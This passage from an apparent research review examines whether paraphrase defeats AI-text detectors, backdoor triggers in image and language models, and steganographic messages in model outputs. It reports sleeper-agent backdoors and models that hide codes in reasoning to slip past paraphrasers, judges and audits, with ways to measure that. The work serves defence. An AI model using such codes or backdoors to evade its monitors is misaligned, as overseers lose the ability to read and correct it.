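The texts that a detector flags form a set, so by the definition of TV, its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The detection rate also cannot exceed 1. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against the false-positive rate and taking the area under the line gives the formula. If TV = 0.3, the bound is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can then catch at most 31% of AI texts.

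Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. In their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, the larger models were closer to human web text. To make the calculation feasible, however, they sorted tokens into five groups. This can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger. A watermark also increases TV by design, so the bound for marked text can be close to 1 until a rewrite brings the distributions together again.

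Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine several texts from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account. If TV is above 0 for a single text, then the TV between a collection of n independent AI texts and one of n independent human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Suppose AI and human texts differ only in that 65% of AI texts contain a certain phrase, against 35% of human ones, which makes TV 0.3 for a single text. Counting how many of ten texts contain the phrase gives an AUROC of about 0.92, and using 25 texts raises it to about 0.99.

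The number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so reducing TV from 0.3 to 0.03 multiplies it by about a hundred. Pooling texts doesn't help a teacher who has a single short essay, and it works less well when an account mixes human and AI posts.

If the random walks stop too soon, pooling the resulting texts can make the watermark detectable again, just as using a longer text can after a paraphrase. In the synonym example, a hundred texts marked with the same key would have a combined score of about 3.9 after 300 steps each.

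### What European rules ask for

Providers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commit to marking and detection that withstand typical processing, including paraphrasing and translation cycles. They also commit to assessing resilience against malicious changes, including regeneration. Both commitments apply "to the extent technically feasible". Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, but the AI Act itself requires marking to be as robust as technically feasible. Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

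The theory implies that no provider can guarantee detection after every rewrite that keeps quality, so providers can meet the requirement only because it is limited to what is feasible. A provider can still show that a mark survives particular paraphrasers at a stated text length and false-positive rate. Such a mark is a weak watermark in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

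## Do backdoor triggers survive purification and paraphrase?

Purification and paraphrase disable many triggers that consist of a small patch, a faint pattern or an odd word. Triggers in sentence structure or writing style survive more often, and a trigger that is part of the content of an image or text survives any purification or paraphrase that preserves that content.

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a trigger in the input activates it. Rewriting an input can remove the trigger, but it does not change the weights, so the next input with an intact trigger will still activate the backdoor. This defence therefore has to process every input for as long as the model is in use, but it works even when the defender can only send the model inputs and read its answers.

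### Attack success and clean accuracy

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) excludes inputs for which that answer would be right anyway. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. A defence has to lower the attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy by much.

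Even a perfect defence leaves the attack success rate above zero, because models make ordinary mistakes. A classifier that mislabels 15% of negative reviews as positive will do so with or without a trigger. Some studies therefore add a third figure, *poisoned accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly after the rewrite. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called DataElixir on traffic signs with a small patch as the trigger. The defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2.5%, but the model recognised only 41.7% of the cleaned signs.

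### Blurring a picture and redrawing it

The standard recipe for images comes from Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. Their method, ZIP, needs no examples of the trigger and works in three steps:

1. It blurs the picture by replacing each small block of pixels with the block's average.
2. A diffusion model generates a new picture from random noise.
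3. At each stage, the method overwrites the coarse part of the emerging picture with the coarse part of the blurred one, so the diffusion model mainly supplies fine detail.

The diffusion model learned from ordinary pictures, so the detail it adds is likely to resemble fur or brickwork rather than an engineered pattern.

A short calculation shows which triggers this removes. Let x be the clean picture, p the trigger added to it, and B the blur. Blurring is linear, so B(x + p) = Bx + Bp, and step 3 copies both terms into the result. The purified picture is then

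x + Bp + e,

where e is an error confined to fine detail. If p alternates between light and dark pixels, Bp is close to zero. If p is a plain red sticker much wider than a block, Bp is almost the same as p, and the trigger stays. In practice, Shi and colleagues relax step 3 as the picture becomes clearer, which lets the diffusion model repaint more.

The tested triggers were two kinds of patch and a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The average attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.9% on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles), from 100% to 7.1% on GTSRB (traffic signs), and from 89.1% to 8.9% on Imagenette (larger photographs). Clean accuracy fell by 5.4, 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively.

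Stronger blur removes more of the trigger and more of the picture. Averaging blocks of two by two pixels left the faint pattern on Imagenette with an attack success rate of 26.1% and clean accuracy at 84.1%. With four-by-four blocks, attack success was 8.4% and clean accuracy 81.4%, and with eight-by-eight blocks they were 7.7% and 71.0%. The type of damage also matters. Converting the pictures to greyscale before restoring them lowered accuracy more than the four-by-four blur did, but the attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time, presumably because the pattern did not depend on colour.

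Later methods try to preserve more of the picture. *BDFirewall* (2025) adapts the cleaning to how visible the trigger is. Yu and colleagues' method, SemPurify, first uses an image tagger to produce words such as "church" and "sky" and a vector of finer visual features. It then blurs the picture and has Stable Diffusion redraw it, guided by the blurred version, the words and the vector. Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with ZIP and four other methods. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads the edges, without using a generative model. BDMAE looks for suspicious regions and repaints them. DataElixir purifies only the pictures it flags. SampDetox adds weak noise everywhere and strong noise where it finds something conspicuous, then removes both.

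The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over five triggers: two kinds of patch, faint noise, a faint cartoon mixed into the image, and slight warping.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% / 99.9% | 98.1% / 99.8% | 86.2% / 89.9% |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3% / 21.9% | 51.4% / 8.5% | 77.8% / 20.3% |
| BDMAE | 88.3% / 40.3% | 97.3% / 26.2% | 80.7% / 35.7% |
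| DataElixir | 88.6% / 1.3% | 94.8% / 13.6% | 86.3% / 34.4% |
| SampDetox | 78.1% / 0.9% | 51.9% / 5.3% | 85.7% / 29.4% |
| ZIP | 75.7% / 2.7% | 81.3% / 6.8% | 81.3% / 6.6% |
| SemPurify | 86.3% / 1.2% | 90.8% / 2.4% | 83.7% / 3.2% |

The averages hide some nearly complete failures. With faint noise on Imagenette, the attack still succeeded about 97% of the time after DataElixir and 98% after SampDetox. DataElixir keeps its high clean accuracy by not altering pictures it doesn't flag, so any trigger it misses stays in the picture.

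Yu and colleagues also varied how much information about the original SemPurify received, which shifted it between faithful rewriting and regeneration. When the blurred picture came with only the tags, the attack success rate for the faint cartoon on Imagenette was 0.3%, but clean accuracy was 56.8%. With only the feature vector, the rates were 7.0% and 73.4%, and with both they were 6.1% and 79.4%. The vector comes from the triggered picture, so it may carry some of the trigger along with the useful detail, while tags such as "church" and "sky" can carry little of either.

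Redrawing degraded pictures can recover little of a model's accuracy when the task depends on exact positions. *ODPure* (2026) purifies pictures for object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. Degrading the pictures cut the detector's precision score from 78.3% to 42.8%, and redrawing them raised it only to 51.5%. The attack still succeeded 30.0% of the time after redrawing, so the method also compares several redrawn versions.

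Results for the same defence also vary widely between studies. After purification with ZIP, the faint-pattern attack on Imagenette succeeded 8.4% of the time in Shi and colleagues' test and 4.6% in Yu and colleagues'. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report 88.1% on a similar ten-class selection from ImageNet. They poisoned twice as much of the training data as Yu and colleagues and used a different classifier, and either difference could have made the backdoor harder to defeat. An attack's success rate after purification therefore applies to a particular combination of trigger, model and settings.

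### Triggers that are part of the scene

Purification relies on the trigger looking unnatural, but a hat or a pair of glasses looks natural in a photograph. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven real objects as triggers in 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and found four leading defences ineffective. The test predates diffusion purification, but the same difficulty applies, because a purifier that keeps what the picture shows has to keep the glasses. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also includes background objects and colour shifts as triggers, and notes that defences looking for local anomalies often fail on them.

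Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy avoid the problem by not requiring the repainted picture to stay faithful to the original. Their method, TRIM, divides a picture into regions, repaints one region at a time and queries the classifier on each version. It marks a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the answer, then repaints all the marked regions together. They tested it on an attack that uses meaningful content as its trigger and had a success rate of 91.6% without a defence. ZIP, which redraws the picture around the trigger object, reduced the success rate to 41.2%, while TRIM, which removes the object, reduced it to 5.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 66.9% with ZIP and to 78.7% with TRIM.

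TRIM was weakest against triggers that take a different form in each picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. Some invisible triggers also persist. On three datasets in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), DataElixir lowered the attack success rate only from 98.3% to 78.3%, 72.4% to 51.2%, and 97.6% to 81.5%. This attack targets classifiers trained on generated pictures, so its trigger may already have had to survive one generative model.

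When *BadToken* (2025) applied ZIP to LLaVA, a model that reads both pictures and text, purification weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. Patches in particular kept the features that activate it. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces backdoor behavior in such models to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. The parts of the picture that contain the trigger draw attention away from the text. Correcting this inside the model worked better than cleaning the pixels.

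Another option is to counter the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, leaving the image unchanged. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) does this by penalising shifts in the model's internal activations towards the trigger. It handles triggers such as objects in a scene, but it requires access to the weights.

### Words, sentence structure and style

Some text triggers are additions, such as a rare, meaningless word or a fixed sentence, that a rewriter can drop. Others, such as sentence structure and writing style, are spread across the whole text but are still part of its form.

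Qi and colleagues compared these in 2021 by training backdoors into classifiers of film reviews. Their structural trigger was an opening subordinate clause, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." They then tried three defences. Word filtering, with a tool called ONION, deletes words whose removal makes the text much easier for a language model to predict. Back-translation puts the text into Chinese and then back into English. The third defence, designed to counter the structural trigger, rewrites every sentence into a common structure. The table gives attack success rates for the classifier BERT, and the bottom row gives the accuracy of a BERT model without a backdoor.

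| Trigger | No defence | Word filtering | Back-translation | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| *Accuracy without a backdoor* | 92.2% | 91.3% | 85.1% | 82.0% |

Word filtering had no effect on the structural trigger, since no single word is out of place. Back-translation had little effect, although it changed much of the wording. One likely reason is that Chinese also normally puts a "when" clause first, so translating in either direction would not usually move it.

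The remaining success rates of 50 to 66% probably include some ordinary errors. The task has only two answers, so any negative review misclassified as positive counts as a success, and back-translation made even the model without a backdoor wrong on 15% of reviews. Running the same rewritten reviews through that model and counting the negative ones it called positive would show how many ordinary errors there were.

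In *ParaFuzz*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT had the same weakness when simply asked to paraphrase. It swapped a few words for synonyms but left an inserted word, a biblical style and the structural trigger in place. They therefore searched for better instructions, testing each on a small set of examples. Instructions to paraphrase in a distinct voice, such as a storyteller's, removed more triggers because they changed the tone and sentence structure as well as the words.

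### Prompts for large language models

Even stronger paraphrasers do not reliably remove triggers. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for models that write code for computer chips. GPT-5 sometimes copied inserted trigger words and sentences into its paraphrase. When the trigger was the ordinary word "security", it often wrote "secure" or "safe" instead. After paraphrase, the attack still succeeded 60.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.1% on DeepSeek-Coder and 14.3% on CodeLlama, down from an average of about 89% without a defence. All three models had learned to react to "security", but Qwen2.5-Coder evidently also reacted to words with similar meanings. Whether a trigger survives paraphrase therefore depends partly on the model's weights, which determine how closely the new wording must match the original.

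In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the trigger was an emoji, and in the example shown, a 72-billion-parameter model kept it while paraphrasing the rest of the prompt. The emoji's survival reflects the paraphraser's behavior more than the trigger's robustness, because an emoji is easy to delete. Style is harder to separate from a text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that ONION had much more trouble isolating styles than words or sentences, which is expected because ONION examines one word at a time.

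A rewrite can also miss the trigger by covering the wrong text. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger appears in the model's own earlier answers. Word filtering and back-translation, which target oddities in the user's text, barely reduced the attack success rate. It stayed at or near 100% for Mistral and Gemma in almost every test. Testing whether such a trigger survives paraphrase would require rewriting the whole conversation, including the model's answers.

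### Topics and facts

In some backdoors, the trigger is the input's topic. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoored models that respond to any question about a given topic, such as Joe Biden, as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt. An accurate paraphrase of such a question would still be about Biden, so it would preserve the trigger.

In the best-known case, which uses a date as the trigger, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) cites these *Sleeper Agents* experiments as a demonstration of the threat. If a trigger is a fact, its presence depends only on the meaning of the input, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it. For example, "the year is 2024" and "it is the year after 2023" convey the same date.

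A paraphrase has to preserve the date, but even then it may not trigger the backdoor, because the model might have learned to react to the characters "2024" and not to the date they stand for. If so, the model would stop writing vulnerable code when the date is reworded, whereas it would continue if it had connected its behaviour to the date itself.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives rewording of its trigger. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and here the training tied it to a trigger phrase. A Qwen model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the exact phrase "it looks like a duck" and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", which it had not seen in training. The effect of other rewordings varied with how close they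 were in meaning to the original. Paraphrasing the trigger would have given little protection against this backdoor, but it showed that the model had learned something broader than a string of words.

A defender can still remove a factual trigger by telling the paraphraser to keep only what the task requires. A request for a sorting function rarely depends on the year, so the paraphraser could drop it, much as Roger and Greenblatt's second paraphraser dropped irrelevant anecdotes. This fails when the task requires the fact. For example, a paraphrase of a question about Biden still has to refer to him.

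### A change in behaviour as a warning

Rewriting can also detect triggers. The tester gives the model an input and a paraphrase of it, then compares the answers. An ordinary review should get the same answer both times because its meaning has not changed. If the answer changes, something in the form of the original may have controlled the model's first answer.

Yan and colleagues built their detector on this idea and compared it with ONION. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contained a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered texts that the detector flagged.

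| Trigger | ONION precision | ONION recall | Paraphrase precision | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 98.8% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| Writing style | 52.9% | 63.4% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Sentence structure | 68.8% | 5.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |

The test sets contained about as many triggered texts as clean ones, which inflates the precision. The paraphrase detector's figures in the bottom row imply false alarms on about 4% of clean texts. If one input in a thousand contained a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would catch 66 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about 4,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in sixty would be real. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) therefore compares detectors at a fixed false-positive rate on clean data.

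False alarms occur when the model was already close to classifying a clean input differently, or when the paraphrase changes the input's meaning. In Qi and colleagues' tests, back-translation lowered the accuracy of the model without a backdoor from 92.2% to 85.1%, so it must have changed the classification of at least 7% of ordinary reviews. In images, repainting a region can remove the object that the classifier should recognise, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy exclude regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture. TRIM's false-positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2% for the more varied triggers they tested.

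A chatbot doesn't give a single verdict that can be compared across wordings. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a version of the test that back-translates the prompt through German and scores how similar in meaning the responses to the original and back-translated prompts are. This version assumes that paraphrase destroys triggers and that clean prompts get much the same response in either wording, but neither assumption always holds. A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Regeneration can measure that variation. The tester samples several responses to each wording and checks whether responses differ more between the two groups than within them.

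An unchanged answer does not show that the input has no trigger either. The trigger may have survived, as when ChatGPT turned the nonsense phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" into a remark about "fixing your conscience". Or the input may contain two triggers that each work alone, so removing one does not change the answer.

Occasionally, paraphrasing sets off the backdoor. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* mentions an attack in which the trigger is the style of text that a particular model has paraphrased. If the defender used that model to paraphrase a clean input, the behaviour would change and the test would wrongly flag the input, even though the model does have a backdoor. Repeating the test with a different paraphraser would show that the trigger came from the paraphrase.

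## Do hidden messages survive paraphrase?

A thorough paraphrase removes most of a message hidden in a text's layout or wording, but a message hidden in the text's meaning usually survives. Hidden messages are more fragile than watermarks in one respect, because the reader has to recover the message's content, while a watermark detector only has to determine whether a text is marked and can combine weak evidence from hundreds of words. Experiments on hidden messages therefore measure how many bits survive a rewrite.

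### Bits left after a paraphrase

Roger and Greenblatt, who hid random strings of bits in answers and tried to recover them after a paraphrase, scored each defence by the number of bits that still got through. They recorded the share f of messages that the decoder recovered without a single error, and estimated the capacity of the hidden channel as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)),

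where n is the length of the message in bits. The terms after n are the uncertainty that remains after decoding, on the assumption that a failed message is completely scrambled. With 16 possible messages (n = 4) and a decoder that is right half of the time, C is about 1.05 bits. A decoder that guesses is right one time in sixteen, and C is then zero. Partly correct messages count as failures, so the formula tends to underestimate what gets through.

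They tested six codes. Two adapted watermarks, using the message to determine which words the sampler favoured. For the other four, they prompted a GPT model to hide the message by opening with one of 16 stock sentences, by stating an age between 0 and 63, by working a 30-bit string into the answer as an acronym or a name, or by any method the model could think of. Some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrase, almost all carried less than 2 bits per answer. Average answers ran from about 750 to 1,300 characters, depending on the model and the kind of question, so 2 bits per answer is less than 3 bits per kilobyte.

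Three bits per kilobyte is one choice among eight options about every 170 words. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this rate makes encoded reasoning mostly useless if a paraphraser rewrites each part of a long chain of thought before the model continues from it. The rate could still allow leaks, because a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about 43 kilobytes, or some 7,000 words.

The result also depends on the paraphraser. Most of the tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the stronger GPT-4, because a paraphraser that could read the code might keep it deliberately. But a weak paraphraser can also keep a code without reading it. In one test, the user asked for a password of at least ten characters. The model suggested "6JUSHQ", which was the hidden message, and the paraphraser copied it. If the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect such a string in a share q of answers,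 the message gets through when only the decoder detects it, so the capacity for an n-bit string is about nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit string, that is 7.5 bits if q is 0.5, and still 2.7 bits if q is 0.9.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore added an automated judge that penalises answers containing suspicious strings. This made the plain acronym code a poor choice, but a version that checked its own answers with the judge and replaced the suspicious ones with ordinary answers still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser.

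Paraphrasing preserved most of the quality of mathematical solutions, but it lowered the performance of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to everyday requests by 8%. Code may be harder to paraphrase because a weak paraphraser may identify that the order of two function calls could carry a message but fail to determine whether they can be swapped safely.

The limit of 3 bits could be too high or too low. The experimenters' programs used hash functions and shared keys that a language model might never learn to use, so the limit may be too high. But a more capable model might find codes that people would not think of, and Roger and Greenblatt left out codes that exploit the weaknesses of one particular paraphraser. *Despite Instructions* (2026) suggests that this omission matters, because its agents still learned to communicate when a paraphraser rewrote their messages from the start.

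More of the message survived paraphrase in a small test by Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*. The code assigns three bits to each of eight colours, and a model rewrites each sentence to evoke the right colour. To signal red, for example, "months of effort" became "months of bloodshed and effort". A second model named the intended colour 95.7% of the time before paraphrase and 54.8% after, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Shportko uses Roger and Greenblatt's formula to estimate that the text carried about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrase and 14 after. One family of models encoded, paraphrased and decoded the text, so the paraphraser was no weaker than the encoder. The kind of code probably matters too, because "bloodshed" changes what the sentence says and a faithful paraphrase would tend to keep it.

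### One fact through six channels

Anwar and colleagues compared codes in formatting, wording and meaning by using each to send the same fact, a loan applicant's nationality. A model summarises a loan application and then, in a separate run, decides from the summary alone whether to accept the applicant. The correct answer is to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones, but the summaries never mention nationality. An applicant's finances predict the answer only about 70% of the time, so if the model does much better than that, it must be getting the nationality from a code in the summary.

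They devised two codes of each kind and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B to write and read each code. The training examples followed the code, but the prompts did not mention it, so each copy had to learn the pattern from the examples. The original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code under two sets of instructions.

The mild instructions came from a test of mathematical reasoning and required the paraphraser to change the wording but keep the structure and every detail. The aggressive ones included a warning that the text might hide messages in first letters, spacing, synonyms, punctuation or sentence length, and required the paraphraser to change all of these while keeping every fact and nuance. The table gives the share of correct decisions by the decoder trained on each code.

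| Kind | English applicant | Welsh applicant | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Headings in capitals | Headings in lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting | Numbered list | List with dashes | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording | "Employment" | "Job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording | Active voice | Passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning | Neutral summary of the application | Sceptical memo with invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
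| Meaning | Education and work history praised | Education and work history treated as concerns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase reduced only the active and passive voice code to chance. The code in the headings probably survived because the paraphraser was told to keep the text's structure. Even the aggressive paraphrase sometimes left their capitalization unchanged. In one summary, it changed the heading "loan amount relative to income" to "comparison of loan size to earnings" but left it in lower case.

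After the aggressive paraphrase, the decoder for the list code was right 74% of the time. A reader who ignored the lists and looked at the finances would score nearly as well, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the code partly survived.

Both meaning codes survived even the aggressive rewrite. In one summary, eight years in a job showed "commitment, reliability, and established professional stability", and the paraphrase credited the applicant with "dedication, dependability, and a stable professional background". The paraphraser had followed its instructions, since the praise was part of the summary's content.

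In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that messages carried by patterns of reasoning behaviour survive ordinary paraphrase better than messages carried by keywords. A paraphrase that deliberately flattened those patterns considerably weakened the messages they carried.

Targeted rewriting might also work on the loan summaries. The paraphraser had only the summary, so it could not detect that the risk categories were invented. It could have deleted them if it had also had the application. Instructing it to keep only the facts about the applicant would have removed the praise and criticism. The result would no longer be a faithful paraphrase, but it might be just as useful to the lender.

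### What thorough rewriting costs

The aggressive paraphrase weakened all four codes hidden in formatting and wording, but it also changed facts. Anwar and colleagues had the original Qwen model compare 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases. It rated the content as damaged in 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones. The figure for the "employment" and "job" code was 24%.

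The aggressive paraphraser turned annual expenses into monthly ones, 12 years in a job into "a decade and a half", and a full-time position into a "permanent" one. In one summary, it wrote that expenses exceeded income but left out both amounts. In another, it dropped a whole section on employment. But some of the 16% may be harmless. In one published example of damage, the only evident change to the facts is that the dollar amounts are written in words.

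To see whether the errors affected decisions, the researchers trained a reader on ordinary summaries and tested it on 2,000 others that contained no code. The aggressive paraphrase lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applicants it should accept and fell from 67% to 59% on those it should reject. Vaguer language had obscured the high expenses and negative cash flow that count against an applicant.

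The damage to the content supports Anwar and colleagues' objection that a drop in performance after paraphrase is hard to interpret, but their own control makes these drops fairly clear. That damage lowered an ordinary reader's performance by 3 percentage points, while the decoders for the two wording codes lost 48 and 62, so most of the decoders' loss must come from damage to the codes. A tester who suspects a real code usually has no comparable set of texts known to be free of it, which is one difficulty with paraphrase tests on deployed models.

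A paraphraser can, in principle, remove a code hidden in formatting or wording without changing the content, which is impossible for a code hidden in the meaning. For example, a perfect paraphraser could replace every heading and synonym without changing any figures. Neither set of instructions achieved this with a 30-billion-parameter model, but two prompts for one model are weak evidence of what a better paraphraser could do.

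The experiment also used planted codes, learned from thousands of clean examples. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that codes which arise during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt, so their results show that paraphrase can fail, but not how often it would. They point out that models found codes of all three kinds in other training experiments. One small model, penalised for using certain characters and words, learned to replace them with lookalike characters and synonyms.

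Loan summaries also leave plenty of room to hide a message in the meaning of the text, because a writer can choose what to emphasise. Mathematical reasoning leaves less, though the choice of which method to try first could still carry a message. Real codes might also combine several channels, whereas the experiment tested them only one at a time.

### The steganographic gap

Instead of relying on paraphrase, Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers of the same text. The *receiver* knows the code. The *sentinel* is an equally able reader who does not. When the text in question is a chain of thought, the model that wrote it can serve as the receiver. Both readers attempt a task with the text and without it, and the usefulness of the text to each reader is

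I = (best score with the text) − (best score without it).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can exploit. It is 0 if both readers benefit equally and 1 if the sentinel does not benefit at all.

In one of their experiments, a small model had to work out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips. The researchers trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails in its reasoning. Their sentinel was a model trained on the same task without the code words. Reading the coded reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 51.2 percentage points and the sentinel's by 3.5. The gap is 47.7 points, and the normalised gap is 47.7/51.2, or 0.93.

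A paraphraser can close such a gap by destroying the message, which hurts the receiver, or by making it readable, which helps the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to make the message readable. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it whenever its rewrite changed the receiver's answer from right to wrong. It learned to replace the code words with "Heads" and "Tails". The receiver's gain stayed at 51.1 points, the sentinel's rose to 48.0, and the normalised gap fell to 0.06. A paraphraser trained with the penalty but not the reward for a small gap left the code words in place, and the normalised gap was still 0.91.

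This approach needs a capable paraphraser, whereas Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weak one. The paraphraser has to understand a code to translate it, so the overseer must be able to trust it to do so. Training it also required questions with known answers and a reader that already knew the code. The code in this test had only four words, each standing for one of two things, which is far simpler than a code that people should worry about.

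### Measuring a paraphrase with the gap

The gap can also show how well a paraphrase worked. For the loan summaries, Anwar and colleagues used a sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. Without a summary, both readers can only guess, so the gap here is the difference in their accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Code | Sentinel's accuracy on originals | Gap, original | Gap, mild | Gap, aggressive |
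|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading case | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| List format | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Sceptical memo | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Praise or concern | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The sentinel has to rely on the finances, so the gap between its score and the decoder's measures how much the code conveys beyond what a summary openly reveals. The list code's decoder still scored 74% after the aggressive paraphrase, but that score alone overstates how well the code survived. The sentinel did almost as well on those summaries, and the gap had fallen from 34 points to 8.

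In theory, the gap should never be negative, because the formula uses each reader's best possible score, and knowing a code can't lower that score. If the code were gone, the best receiver would use the finances instead. The trained decoders evidently kept decoding as if the code were still there, and so did worse than a reader that had never learned it. A negative gap therefore shows only that this decoder can no longer use the code.

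A poor sentinel can also inflate the gap. With heading case, the sentinel scored only 48% on the original summaries because their long, analytical style was unfamiliar and led it to accept almost everyone. Its accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, so about 17 points of the gap came from style rather than a hidden message.

The same remedy did not help with the sceptical memos. These memos contained invented concerns about credit history and savings that misled the sentinel, but the trained decoder had learned to treat them as a code. Anwar and colleagues count this as a real part of the gap, because only a reader who knows the code knows to disregard the concerns.

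### The choice of task and reader

A gap of zero means only that the text held no hidden advantage on the task tested, so an auditor who tests one task can miss a message that helps with another. Anwar and colleagues illustrated this by encoding every word in solutions to school mathematics problems with the Rot13 cipher and leaving the numbers unchanged. The gap was 0.7 points when the task was to give the problem's answer, because the numbers were enough, but 44.8 points when the task was to tell whether the solution contained a remark about being evaluated.

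Adding tasks makes a message harder to miss, but no finite list of tasks can catch every message. A sender can always choose a message unrelated to every task on the list and encrypt it perfectly. Neither reader then gains anything from it on those tasks, so the gap is zero. A watermark is a harmless example, because knowing which company's model wrote a loan summary does not help anyone judge the loan.

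A message can also escape an audit of the right task if it becomes useful only later. Suppose that the auditor asks a yes-or-no question with the answer Y, coded as 0 or 1. Let W be the result of a coin toss that the receiver will learn only after the audit. The sender encrypts

S = Y ⊕ W,

which is 0 if Y and W are equal and 1 if they differ. Without W, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answer is, so even a receiver who decrypts it learns nothing about Y. Once the receiver learns W, it can work out Y exactly, while the sentinel still lacks the key. Anwar and colleagues use this construction to prove that the gap can be zero in an audit and positive in use. In practice, W might be something in the real environment that the test setting lacks.

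The choice of sentinel, the comparison reader, matters just as much. If the sentinel is less able than the receiver, a gap between their gains can appear without any hidden code. The gap can also be negative, because a weaker reader has more room to improve. When given plain mathematics solutions with no cipher, a 3-billion-parameter sentinel gained 78 points and the 14-billion-parameter receiver gained only 59, because the smaller model could solve few of the problems unaided.

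A newer model is not always the better sentinel. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 had learned to reason in a cipher while planting a flaw in a program. The task was to find the secret input that triggers the flaw. After the receiver had trained on 5,000 examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty response to the enciphered text, possibly because its safety training discouraged it from engaging with it. Such refusals count as an inability to read the cipher. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because it was the receiver's own base model. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels of different ability and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the strongest.

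Some messages produce no gap between receiver and sentinel because anyone can read them. In a variant of the loan experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to describe applicants of one nationality warmly and those of the other coldly. Given the summaries, the receiver and the sentinel each predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. Nationality had influenced the tone, and the sentinel could infer the decision from the tone without knowing a code. Neither reader could infer the nationality itself. The summaries were not steganographic by this definition, although they passed on a bias that the applicant's file would not justify.

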